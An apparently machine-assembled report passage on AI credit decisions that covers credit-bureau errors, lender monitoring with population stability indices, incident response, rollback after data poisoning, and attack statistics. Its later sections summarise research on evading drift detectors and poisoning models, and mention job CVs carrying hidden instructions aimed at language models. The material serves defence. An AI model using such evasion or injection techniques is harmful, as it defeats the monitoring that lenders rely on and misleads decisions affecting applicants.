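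Pennsylvania settled with Equifax over the coding error for $485,000 in March 2024. New York settled for $725,000 in January 2025, in a case involving 76,000 residents whose credit scores had fallen, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). That same month, the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty for both the coding error and Equifax's handling of disputes.

The largest payment will come from the class action, which Equifax agreed in August 2026 to settle for $100 million while denying that it had broken the law. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026), and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027 (Gibbs Mura, *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting*).

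The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) gives an equal share to everyone who makes a valid claim, including people whose scores were too high. A person who lost a mortgage gets the same amount as one whose score moved by a point. If all 4 million people claimed, each would get $25 before legal fees and other costs are deducted.

### The breach of Vietnam's credit database

Vietnam's National Credit Information Center (CIC), which the central bank manages, supplies borrowing records to the country's lenders. On 10 September 2025, the national cyber emergency team received a report of an intrusion at the CIC. The team found signs of an attempt to steal personal data, according to Luu (2025), in *Cyberattack signs detected at Vietnam's national credit database*.

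The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports in *Breach of Vietnam Credit Database May Trigger Company Notification Obligations* (2025) that a hacker group claimed responsibility for the breach and allegedly offered more than 160 million records for sale. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so if the figure is accurate, it probably counts many of them more than once. Paganini (2025), in *ShinyHunters Attack National Credit Information Center of Vietnam*, names the group as ShinyHunters and says it claimed to have used a known flaw that the center had not patched.

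According to the public evidence, the intruders copied records, and there is no report that they changed any. The State Bank of Vietnam's press statement, *Thông cáo báo chí về sự cố*, explains that CIC does not collect deposit balances, card numbers or payment histories, but does not discuss whether the credit records were still accurate. A year later, Intelligence Online's *Le Vietnam investit massivement contre les cyberattaques* (2026) still described the incident as a data leak. Thieves who plan to sell data also have a reason not to alter it, since a changed record might reveal the intrusion. But no authority seems to have published the result of a check for altered records.

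The central bank told CIC to keep its service running, which spared lenders an outage. This would not have made their decisions less accurate if the intruders only copied records, but if they had also altered some, CIC would have passed the false entries on to every lender that requested them. Lenders could check for altered records without access to CIC's systems by comparing the loans they had reported with CIC's copy. Each bank could check only its own loans, but if all of them did so, they would cover most of the database.

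### Living people in the American death records

The US Social Security Administration keeps records of deaths so that it can stop paying benefits to people who have died. Banks and credit bureaus use the records to detect criminals who apply in a dead person's name. In April 2025 The New York Times and the Associated Press reported that the agency had entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in these records.

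The government said it wanted to make them leave the country. Without a usable Social Security number, they would find it hard to work legally, receive benefits, or keep a bank account or credit card. Many had entered the United States lawfully under temporary programmes and received valid numbers. The administration said the first people on the list were convicted criminals and suspected terrorists, but The Washington Post reported that agency staff had checked some of the youngest and found no evidence of crimes.

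Critics objected that the agency was knowingly recording false information and punishing people without a hearing. According to the Post, a senior technology manager at the agency had warned that the plan was illegal and could declare the wrong people dead. There seems to be no public count of the loans or bank accounts people lost as a result.

A false death record entered on officials' instructions is harder for a lender to detect than an intruder's alteration. The people who made the change had access to the system, so login records would look normal. Checking several credit bureaus would not help if they all took the false record from the same agency. Whether the change counts as tampering depends on whether the officials had the legal right to order it, which the critics disputed.

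A lender could treat a recorded death as a reason to check the applicant's identity, for example by asking them to bring a passport to a branch, instead of refusing automatically. But this doesn't correct the record, and the next bank, employer or benefits office may refuse the same person.

### American duties on accuracy, disputes and refusals

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a wrong entry violates this requirement only if the bureau failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The act is all the more important because other claims may fail. In the Equifax case, the judge dismissed a negligence claim in 2023 because the plaintiffs could not identify a duty of care that the bureau owed them (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*).

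People also have to show that an error harmed them. TransUnion, another of the three main bureaus, marked more than 8,000 people as potential matches to names on a government sanctions list. A jury awarded them $60 million. But in 2021 the Supreme Court held that more than 75% of them had no standing to sue because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any outside business, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023).

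Anyone can dispute an entry for free. The bureau must notify whoever supplied the entry within five business days and complete its investigation within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must report the result within another five business days.

In practice, the investigation may consist of asking the furnisher, the company that supplied the data, whether the data was correct. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB found that it usually sent the furnisher one or two numeric codes describing the complaint, received a two-digit code in reply and accepted the answer without review, even when the customer's documents contradicted it. Some entries that Equifax had deleted later reappeared, for example when a debt collector sold the debt to another company.

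In a more recent case, when a customer named Kaplan disputed a credit card charge, TransUnion contacted her bank, Wells Fargo, and told her the charge was legitimate. She and the bank later resolved their disagreement, and the charge came off her account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in *Kaplan v. Trans Union LLC* (2026). TransUnion had relied on one side of the dispute to settle it, although the removal does not prove that the charge was wrong.

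If a credit report contributed to a lender's refusal of a loan, the lender must name the bureau, disclose the score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must also give the main reasons for the refusal or explain how to ask for them. Jenkins says she discovered her wrong score through a refusal letter. But a letter that gives "too many recent enquiries" as the reason would look plausible to someone who did not know that the bureau's date had stuck.

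These duties remain in force. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including some on credit reporting, but that did not change either act. Equifax's promises to Pennsylvania last until March 2028 and include reviewing code that could lower people's scores before releasing it.

### How can a lender check data it does not own?

A second bureau's report is most useful when the first bureau has made an error that the second does not share. The 2022 error was in Equifax's software, so a score from another bureau would probably have exposed the 130-point gap that Jenkins describes. Smaller errors are harder to spot, because bureaus often hold slightly different records and their scores differ anyway. A lender could limit the cost by buying the second report only for applicants near the cut-off.

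Comparing two bureaus' files does not catch errors that both bureaus got from the same source. Suppose that 2% of each bureau's files contain a serious error. If the errors were independent, both bureaus would be wrong about the same person only 0.04% of the time. If half of the errors came from a lender that reports to both, the figure would be about 1%, and in most of those cases both files would contain the same error. A third bureau with the same source would have it too. It is better to check a doubtful entry at its origin, such as the court that recorded a bankruptcy, or to ask the applicant for evidence.

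A check on each day's average score would probably have missed the Equifax error. At the big bank in the Wall Street Journal's report, 18% of scores were wrong by an average of 8 points. Even if all the errors had been in the same direction, they would have changed the average by only 1.4 points. With 1,000 applicants a day and a typical standard deviation of 80 points, chance alone moves the daily average by about 2.5 points.

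The lender can also check individual inputs. The age of an applicant's oldest account should increase by a day every day. A bureau could supply a test record that the lender requests each morning, and if the account stopped getting older, the lender would first suspect the date used to calculate its age. The lender should also look for scores that repeat too often. If 2% of applicants suddenly have a score of exactly 700, a program is probably filling in an average.

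Many lenders store bureau data so that they can keep working when the bureau is down. Limiting the age of these copies prevents decisions based on debts that have since changed, but it does not catch scores that were wrong when stored. A lender that stored a wrong Equifax score on 5 April 2022 and allowed copies up to 30 days old could have used it until 5 May, almost four weeks after the repair. A copy from 10 March would have been more reliable than the newer score. Lenders should keep the previous copy for comparison and discard any copies the bureau later finds to be wrong.

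Lenders can do that only if they know about the error. Equifax started its investigation on 22 March, but the complaint says it only began telling lenders in May. If their contracts had required notice of a suspected error within 48 hours, Equifax would have had to tell them by 24 March, with 15 days of wrong scores still to come. Contracts should also require notice of planned changes to scoring software, so that lenders can watch more closely on the day of the change. Small lenders may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large bureau, and no contract can make a bureau report an error it has not noticed. Equifax's settlement with Pennsylvania requires better testing but sets no deadline for telling lenders about mistakes.

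Once a lender has a warning, it can postpone the decisions that the error might change. A 25-point error shifts the log-odds in the toy scorecard by 0.25, so with a cut-off of 10%, the lender could hold applicants whose calculated probability is between 8.0% and 12.5% and decide the rest as usual. It would still have to find and reconsider the applications it decided before the warning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, which would have been long enough to wait for Equifax's repair. But a hold based on 25 points would not protect someone whose score is wrong by 130. If the bureau cannot say how large its errors are, the lender should get a score from another source or hold every application that depends on the faulty one.

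## How does a lender tell an attack from a fault, and how does it recover?

Suppose a lender that normally approves 60% of its applicants approves 66% one week. Somebody may have tampered with the model, or a data feed may have broken. The system may also be working correctly, if a marketing campaign has attracted safer borrowers or wages have risen. The lender can look for other changes that would accompany each cause.

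| Cause | What else the lender would expect to see | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the model or cut-off | Incomes, debts and bureau scores look the same as before | Signed copy of the model, record of changes |
| Broken feed | One input shifts suddenly for everyone whose data come from that feed | Supplier's original data, recent software releases |
| Marketing campaign | More people apply, mostly through the advertised channel | Marketing department |
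| Change in the economy | Several inputs shift over months, at other lenders too | Published figures on wages and unemployment |

A few dishonest applicants may not noticeably change the approval rate. Security alarms may not help either, since the Cloud Security Alliance points out that attacks on AI need not involve malware, a stolen password or a break-in.

Repayment records would eventually reveal many bad decisions, but they take months to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. Regulated firms also test software changes before releasing them, so six months or more can pass between first suspecting a problem and confirming it. Missed first payments give an earlier sign, within weeks of the loan, but a fraud ring that makes three payments before stopping would look like good customers.

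### The population stability index

Lenders commonly watch for changes with the population stability index (PSI), which compares this month's scores with those from a reference period. The lender divides the scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of applicants in band i during the reference period, and cᵢ is the share now. The index is zero if the two sets of shares are the same and rises as they differ more.

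Suppose four risk bands each held 25% of applicants and now hold 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%, from riskiest to safest. The middle bands add nothing to the PSI because their shares haven't changed. The riskiest adds −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 and the safest adds 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009, so the PSI is about 0.02.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The lender in the example would therefore get no alert. Yet if the lender approves the two safest bands, its approval rate has risen from 50% to 55%.

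These limits are the same regardless of the number of applicants. With 10,000 applicants in four bands, chance alone typically produces a PSI of about 0.0003, so a value of 0.02 is almost certainly a real change. With 100 applicants in ten bands, chance alone would produce a PSI above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. A lender should therefore calculate a limit for its own number of applicants and bands.

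Even a well-chosen limit would miss a small, targeted attack. Suppose an insider moves 50 of 10,000 applicants from the riskiest band to the safest. The four bands' shares change from 25% each to 24.5%, 25%, 25% and 25.5%, and the PSI is 0.0002, which is less than chance normally produces. If each of the 50 receives $10,000, the lender has made $500,000 of bad loans without a visible change in the index.

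### Checks for small attacks

To find 50 bad decisions among 10,000, a lender has to examine individual cases or look for connections between them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test applications with known answers | An altered model or the wrong version of it | False data about real applicants |
| A second model run in parallel | Cases on which the two models disagree | False data that both models receive |
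| Re-checks of random approvals against outside records | False incomes and debts, whoever entered them | Cases outside the sample, and errors in the outside records |
| Links between applications | Rings that share phones, addresses or bank accounts | Lone applicants and careful rings |

Solozobov expects comparing two models to raise fewer false alarms than tracking statistics on one, because the two should still agree after a harmless change in the applicants. However, models trained on the same corrupted data may make the same mistake.

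Random re-checks are more likely to find a bad case if the lender can do more of them. If the 50 bad cases are among 6,000 approvals, a sample of 100 has a 57% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 350 has a 95% chance. The lender can improve its chances by concentrating on people it only narrowly approved, because a small false entry is most likely to have changed the decision in those cases. If all 50 are among 1,000 narrow approvals, 100 checks will almost certainly find one. The lender should still check some other approvals, because an attacker who learns of the rule can falsify enough to pass the cut-off by a wide margin.

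Links between applications can expose a whole fraud ring at once. Fifty new loans paid into six bank accounts are suspicious even if every application looks ordinary. But couples share accounts, and colleagues may apply from the same office network, so a link is a reason to investigate rather than to refuse.

### False alarms

Each extra check adds false alarms. If a lender runs 100 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it gets one false alarm a day on average. If a real problem occurs once every three months, staff would investigate about 90 false alarms for each real problem, and would probably start to ignore alarms.

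Setting each check to give a false alarm once in 10,000 days would reduce the total to one every 100 days, but the checks would miss smaller changes. The lender could instead wait until two different checks raise an alarm. This works well against random variation, but a marketing campaign could trigger both.

Each new check of the data is another chance for a false alarm, but some statistical tests avoid this problem. For example, suppose 2% of borrowers normally miss their first payment and the lender wants to know if the share has risen to 4%. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of $1. For each new loan, it multiplies the stake by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 if the borrower misses the first payment, and by 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98 otherwise.

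While the true share is 2%, the stake does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, however often the lender checks. If the share has risen to 4%, the stake typically reaches $100 after about 580 loans. A lender that runs 100 such tests can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% by raising each test's limit to $10,000, but this doubles the wait. Solozobov recommends tests of this kind for future monitoring systems, though his own experiment used fixed limits.

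### Can monitoring distinguish an attack from drift?

Drift is a change over time in the people who apply, or in how their details relate to repayment. Solozobov used 590,540 card transactions to test whether checks on a model's scores, inputs and confidence could detect drift without known outcomes. The checks detected every artificial change to the inputs, but when the inputs stayed the same and different transactions were fraudulent, they never detected the change.

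No method that uses only the inputs could have done so. In lending, the same problem would arise in a town whose main employer is about to close. Its residents' applications look the same as last year's, but more of the borrowers will default. A fraudster who copies a good customer's profile also creates this problem.

Drift alarms are also poor evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector on network data from internet-connected devices while attackers poisoned the training data. Few of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and there was no clear overlap when the attackers flipped the training labels. A lender that treated each alarm as an attack would mostly investigate changes that no attacker caused, and could still miss the poisoning.

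Attackers may also try to evade the monitoring. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detectors can miss drift that follows certain patterns. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested ways of altering malicious software to look harmless to a classifier while keeping the classifier's scores close to their usual distribution. With very small alterations, the population stability index (PSI) was 0.0025 for an ordinary attack and 0.0008 for one designed to limit the shift in scores. Larger alterations fooled the classifier more often but also raised the PSI.

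*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a human analyst received the 500 most unusual files, so an attack had to fool the classifier and also stay out of those 500. Larger alterations generally worked better against the classifier alone, but they sometimes worked worse against the combination because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned training examples could backfire in the same way. The choice of detector also mattered a great deal. One detector was much easier to fool when it used an ordinary classifier network than when it used a network trained to keep harmless and malicious files far apart.

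These experiments used malware, and malware writers can add code to a file almost at will. Loan applicants control fewer fields, but they have the same reason to keep their changes small. Zeng and colleagues list the robustness of monitoring signals among the under-explored problems in financial AI, so lenders have little direct evidence of how well their own monitors would resist such an attack.

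### Diagnosis

When an alarm seems serious, the lender should preserve the evidence before it repairs anything. Restoring the old model may overwrite the altered one, and restarting a server can erase traces of an intruder. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends recording every action taken and making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment. If a language model read the applicants' documents, the lender should also keep the model's original answers, because it may answer differently when it reads the same payslip again. But copying should not delay an urgent stop, since the lender can suspend payouts without destroying evidence.

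Next, the lender compares the live model, its settings and the training data with signed copies. If the model differs, the change log may show whether an approved release explains the difference. If the model matches its signed copy and gives the same results when the lender re-scores stored applications, the cause is probably in the inputs or was already in the model when it was approved.

The lender then looks for something the affected decisions have in common. Suppose it has found 50 suspicious approvals.

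| Feature | Share of the 50 | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Application came through the website | 80% | 82% |
| Income came from a particular payroll company | 34% | 30% |
| Decision followed Tuesday's software release | 48% | 50% |
| One employee's account edited the application | 76% | 2% |

Most of the 50 came through the website, but so did just as many ordinary approvals. The employee's account is the feature that stands out. This does not prove the employee is guilty, because somebody may have stolen the password. The lender should check where the logins came from and whether the employee was at work.

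Poisoned training data are harder to trace. *Delta-Influence* (2024) can start from a single wrong decision and uses influence functions to estimate how much each training record contributed to it. Retraining without the records it identified removed several kinds of poisoning. Other tracing methods need information saved during training (*Beware What You Autocomplete*, 2026), so a lender has to plan for them before training the model.

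*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) looks for the smallest number of training labels that would have to change to reverse a decision. If relabelling two loans could have turned a refusal into an approval, those two loans are worth checking, whereas if it would take 2,000, somebody would have had to tamper on a large scale. A small number does not prove tampering, because any applicant near the cut-off may have one.

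A lender may be able to tell what was changed but not why. The file contains the same number whether an engineer set the scorecard's constant to −4.3 by mistake or for a bribe. Deleted log entries, or benefits that go mainly to the engineer's friends, would suggest intent.

In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose that the US standards agency NIST develop separate guidance for attacks on AI and for misuse or malfunction. A lender usually doesn't know at first which guidance it needs. Until it knows, it should take the precautions against an attack that are easy to take, such as replacing passwords and access keys, because an intruder may have left another way in, whereas a software bug will not return once engineers have removed every copy of it.

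### Restoring the model and the data

To contain the damage while it investigates, the lender suspends the suspect account, feed or model and switches to its prepared fallback. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies real responses to AI incidents, separates containment from investigating the cause. The lender should assign them to different people if it can, so that pressure to reopen does not cut the investigation short.

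A lender can recover by returning to an earlier model that it trusts, which engineers call a rollback. Restoring the model file may not be enough, because the old model may have been built for monthly income when the application form now collects annual figures. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a tested rollback procedure that covers settings, software versions and stored data as well as the model. The paper is about AI agents, but its advice applies to lending too.

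A clean model will still make wrong decisions if the stored data are corrupt. If a clerk had raised an applicant's saved bureau score from 640 to 655, the restored model would read 655 and approve her again. If the clerk had instead relabelled defaults as "repaid", the restored model would work well until it was next retrained on the false labels.

False data also spread to other records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback is complete only when it has repaired everything found to derive from the corrupted item. For a lender, that could include stored scores, credit limits, lists of preapproved customers and the training table. Backups may contain the false data too. If the clerk began in March and the lender notices in June, the April and May backups are corrupt. The February backup is clean but lacks three months of genuine loans and payments, which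 the lender has to add back from other records.

Retraining without the suspect loans works only if the lender finds enough of them. The fraud ring described earlier repaid 150 small loans, which reduced a segment's default rate from 15% to 8.6%. To bring the rate back above the 10% cut-off, the lender must find and remove at least 51 of those loans. If it removes 120, the rate rises to 13%.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining. Existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the model's owner has identified less than 80% of the corrupted records, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). *MUBox* (2025) found that, for image classifiers, results vary greatly with the type of attack even when the owner has identified the poisoned data. Most credit models are small enough to retrain from scratch, which is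 simpler and easier to verify. The lender should then reintroduce the model in stages and monitor it more closely than usual.

### Re-deciding cases and telling people

Repairing a system does not help the people it has already refused. If a lender decides 10,000 applications a day and takes ten days to notice a fault, it has to re-score up to 100,000 applications. Software can do this quickly, but if 2% of those 100,000 decisions change, staff have 2,000 cases to deal with.

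| Original decision | Corrected decision | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Offer the loan, and consider compensation for costs such as a dearer loan elsewhere |
| Approve | Refuse | Stop further borrowing where the contract allows, and offer help to those who cannot afford the payments |
| Approve | Approve at a lower interest rate | Correct the rate and refund the difference |
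| Refuse | Refuse for different reasons | Send the correct reasons |

To judge whether it wronged someone, the lender should use the facts as they stood on the day of the original decision, but it needs current facts before it lends. Restoring the model cannot undo a loan already paid out, and the lender usually has to honour the contract if the borrower was honest. The lender should also mark the faulty decisions in its records so that nobody later uses them as examples of normal lending.

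In the Institute for Future Initiatives' planning case, Bank A stores the AI's judgments, records abnormalities and investigates their causes, and applicants can contest a result. The summary of controls does not include a review of everyone affected by a fault, and an applicant who doesn't know about the fault has no particular reason to contest her refusal.

The lender may also have to notify the authorities. The Coalition for Secure AI lists DORA and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) among the European rules with strict deadlines, and notes that all 50 American states have their own breach laws. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes altered data as well as leaked data, so a lender may have to report tampering with income records even if nobody copied them. Since the deadlines can pass before the lender knows the cause, it should report what it knows and correct the report later.

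### Exercises and authorised attacks

Incident plans often fail on practical details, such as who is allowed to stop lending on a Sunday. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an imagined incident every quarter, and also running technical drills in which staff restore systems and time the recovery. The drills are needed because a discussion can reveal that two departments each expect the other to call the regulator, but not that a backup doesn't open.

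British regulators run a programme of authorised attack tests called CBEST, in which banks, insurers and other important financial firms let security specialists try to break into their live systems as real attackers would. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* assesses prevention separately from detection and response. This matters because a firm may keep most attackers out and still fail to notice one who gets in.

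American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the 2025 round of tests again found gaps in basic defences, particularly patching and the control of identities and access. Smaller lenders are unlikely to be better prepared, because the institutions tested were large, closely supervised and had reason to expect such tests.

The UK's 2024 cyber stress test examined how firms would respond to a disruption. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), firms may be unable to move complex wholesale payments to another provider. Customer firms therefore need to know in advance how an interruption would affect them. A lender that relies on one bank to pay out its loans could have the same difficulty.

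To test whether it would notice false data, a lender could run a copy of its lending system and have a small team secretly alter 50 applications, relabel some old loans and change one model setting. The lender would then measure how long its usual staff take to notice each change, how many of the 50 altered applications they find, and whether the restored system decides those applications correctly. A break-in test or an outage exercise would not necessarily show whether the lender would notice false data.

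## How often does each kind of attack or failure happen?

Nobody publishes a count of how often AI lending systems make wrong decisions. Regulators and security companies count computer incidents at financial firms, and in their figures outages are far more common than reported break-ins. There is much less evidence on dishonest applicants, insider tampering and silent failures. Researchers also disagree about whether criminals use the kinds of attacks on models that are studied in laboratories.

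### Who counts incidents, and what do they miss?

The EU has the broadest official count. Banks and other firms covered by DORA must report major technology incidents, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 for 2025. UK firms report material incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which published totals for 2021 to 2026 in *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026).

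Other counts do not depend on reports to a regulator. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The finance edition of the *ENISA Threat Landscape* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 488 publicly reported incidents in European finance between January 2023 and June 2024. *Hacking attempts on BOK, state lenders top 1 million* (Choi, 2026) gives figures for hacking attempts on South Korea's central bank and three state lenders.

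| Source | What counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| European Supervisory Authorities | Incidents that seriously affect systems behind critical or important functions | Smaller incidents, firms outside DORA, and the 15% or so of cases with no final report by February 2026 |
| FCA | Material incidents that firms report to it | Incidents that firms do not notice or report |
| Verizon | Events that harm integrity, confidentiality or availability | Cases that none of its contributors handled |
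| *ENISA Threat Landscape* | Publicly reported incidents | Incidents that firms kept private |
| Choi | Hacking attempts, successful or not | Commercial banks, insiders and accidents |

Counts of attempts are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed. The four Korean institutions recorded 1,024,478 attempts in the first nine months of 2026 but have reported no resulting breach since 2020. By early November, 37 other Korean financial firms had reported 40 actual incidents.

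An industry's share of attacks also depends on the data source. Finance and insurance made up 27% of the cases in IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's emergency response work. In Verizon's data, the sector made up 12% of incidents and 6% of breaches.

All of these counts probably miss silent failures. Most European incidents qualified as major because of how long a service was down or how many customers or transactions were affected. A lending system that keeps running but approves the wrong people meets neither criterion until somebody notices the errors. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, so they are useful for finding examples but not for estimating rates. When asked how many incidents involved suppliers of AI services, the FCA replied that it does not record that detail.

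### Outages, suppliers and break-ins

EU banks reported an average of 0.57 major incidents each in 2025, or one every 21 months. The average overstates the number of separate events, because when a supplier fails, every affected bank reports it, and many small banks share one system. Firms could give several causes for one incident, so the shares below overlap.

| Description of the incident | Share of the EU total |
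|---|---|
| Caused by a system failure or malfunction | About 50% |
| Caused by an external event | 32% |
| Began with a failure at another company | 29% |
| Caused by a failed process | 19% |
| Caused by human error | 12% |
| Related to cybersecurity | 10% |

The external events included a power cut across Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Large banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many customers could not reach the banks because they had no internet connection. A lender's record of server availability would not have shown this problem.

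If cybersecurity made up 10% of major incidents at banks, as it does across the financial sector, each bank would report a major cybersecurity incident about every 18 years. A third of the attacks flooded a service with traffic, and 31% involved "data exfiltration and manipulation", including identity theft. That category combines copying data with changing it, so the largest official count in Europe doesn't measure how often intruders alter records.

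British figures on suppliers are similar. Firms reported 5,313 incidents to the FCA between 2021 and mid-2026, and 1,421 of them (27%) involved a failure at another company. Cyberattacks caused 391 of those 1,421, and only 64 involved cloud providers.

Firms that serve consumers reported 749 incidents in 2024, up from 644 in 2021, according to the FCA's *Minimising the impact of operational disruptions*. The regulator thinks greater awareness partly explains the increase. It rates the average impact as low, at 1.34 on a scale that goes up to 6.

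Reported cyber incidents, by contrast, fell by almost three quarters in four years, to 63 in 2025/26 (Insurance Age's *FOI*). The FCA still describes the cyber threat as high and growing. It is unclear from the totals alone whether better defences have stopped more attacks from becoming material incidents or firms are reporting fewer of them.

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance, including 1,300 breaches, which Verizon defines as confirmed disclosures of data to someone unauthorised. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 22% of the breaches, phishing in 20% and stolen passwords in 15%. Another company was involved in 34%. These are shares of known cases, and Verizon does not say how many firms its contributors watched, so a lender cannot use them to estimate its yearly chance of being attacked.

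### Insiders and dishonest applicants

Insiders were behind 12% of the finance breaches in Verizon's data, or roughly 156 cases, down from 22% a year earlier. Most of these were accidents, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026). But when a loan officer lowers a customer's recorded debts, no data is disclosed, so the case would not count as a breach. At the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied, about 5,600 applications went from fail to pass after officers re-entered data. Some of those changes were honest corrections, but the total is large enough to suggest that breach statistics miss most insider tampering in lending.

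The incident counts also leave out most application fraud, because lying on a form does not involve breaking into a system. Fraud-prevention bodies keep their own tallies, but these include only the lies that lenders catch. A lender can get a better estimate by verifying a random sample. If it checks 500 approved applicants against tax records and finds 15 with seriously overstated incomes, the rate among all approved applicants is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%. The check would not show how many of the 15 intended to deceive.

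There is not even a partial count of silent failures. The known cases at Wells Fargo, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Equifax came to light because the companies or their regulators eventually investigated, and nobody knows how many similar errors are still running.

### Surveys of people who build AI systems

Surveys can reveal attacks that firms never report publicly. In an early survey, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. These organisations could have been attacked without knowing it.

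Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but the practitioners' descriptions of these incidents make the figure much less striking.

| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to a model | 6 |
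| Other attack unrelated to a model, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Only five people (3.6%) described attacks on a model, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the clearest poisoning case, a partner company's employees feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

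Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, and several people declined because they knew little about the subject or had never encountered it. This may have made attacks look more common than they are, although unnoticed attacks would make them look less common. The question did not specify a period, so 3.6% is not a yearly rate. Only about seven participants worked in finance or insurance, too few to draw conclusions about lenders.

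### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities, Meta and security companies, argues that research has drifted away from practice because many papers demonstrate powerful algorithmic attacks, while actual attackers use simple tactics. The group could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

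The applicant in the toy scorecard would gain little from a gradient because she already knows that a higher income helps. If the lender does not verify her income, overstating it by 6% is enough.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection systems: outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, they cannot freely query the system, and the inputs constrain one another. The limit on queries is a much weaker obstacle in lending, because quotation pages are meant for outsiders to use. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases instead of reporting a new search, so it adds little evidence that such cases were still lacking in 2026.

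The lack of known attacks on models does not prove that there are none, because such attacks are hard to notice. A carefully altered application looks like an honest one, and even the practitioners in Grosse's survey could not always distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. But a simple lie is just as hard to notice, so the difficulty of detection does not show that attackers prefer the more sophisticated method.

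Firms also have reasons to stay silent about attacks, since publicity could frighten customers and show other criminals what works. Verizon mentions a "culture of secrecy" that often leaves it without specific details of an incident. *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector* (Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić, 2024) says that attackers poisoned a financial institution's fraud detector so that it approved fraudulent transactions. The paper names no institution, date or source, so nobody can check whether this happened.

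Sophisticated attacks no longer require much expertise, because an AI agent can write the search program and train the substitute model. The attacker still needs a way to query the lender, usable identities and documents that support the false answers.

Most of the evidence since 2025 supports Apruzzese and colleagues on attackers' methods. Verizon found that criminals were using AI at many stages of an attack, but mainly to carry out familiar techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques with no more than one known earlier example. The figures on criminals' use of AI end in February 2026, before this year's much stronger models, but the Korean attackers of autumn 2026 also seem to have relied on ordinary security flaws. Verizon's findings and the Korean attacks both concern break-ins, however, so we can learn little from them about what loan applicants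 do.

Attackers do target models directly, though. Zhang and colleagues found roughly 140 CVs with hidden instructions meant to manipulate a language model, each needing only a sentence of plain English. A lender should therefore expect attacks on its models, but it has more reason to prepare for false incomes and hidden text than for calculated changes to a dozen fields. High success rates in laboratories show what an attacker could achieve, but they don't measure how many have tried.

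### Frequency and damage

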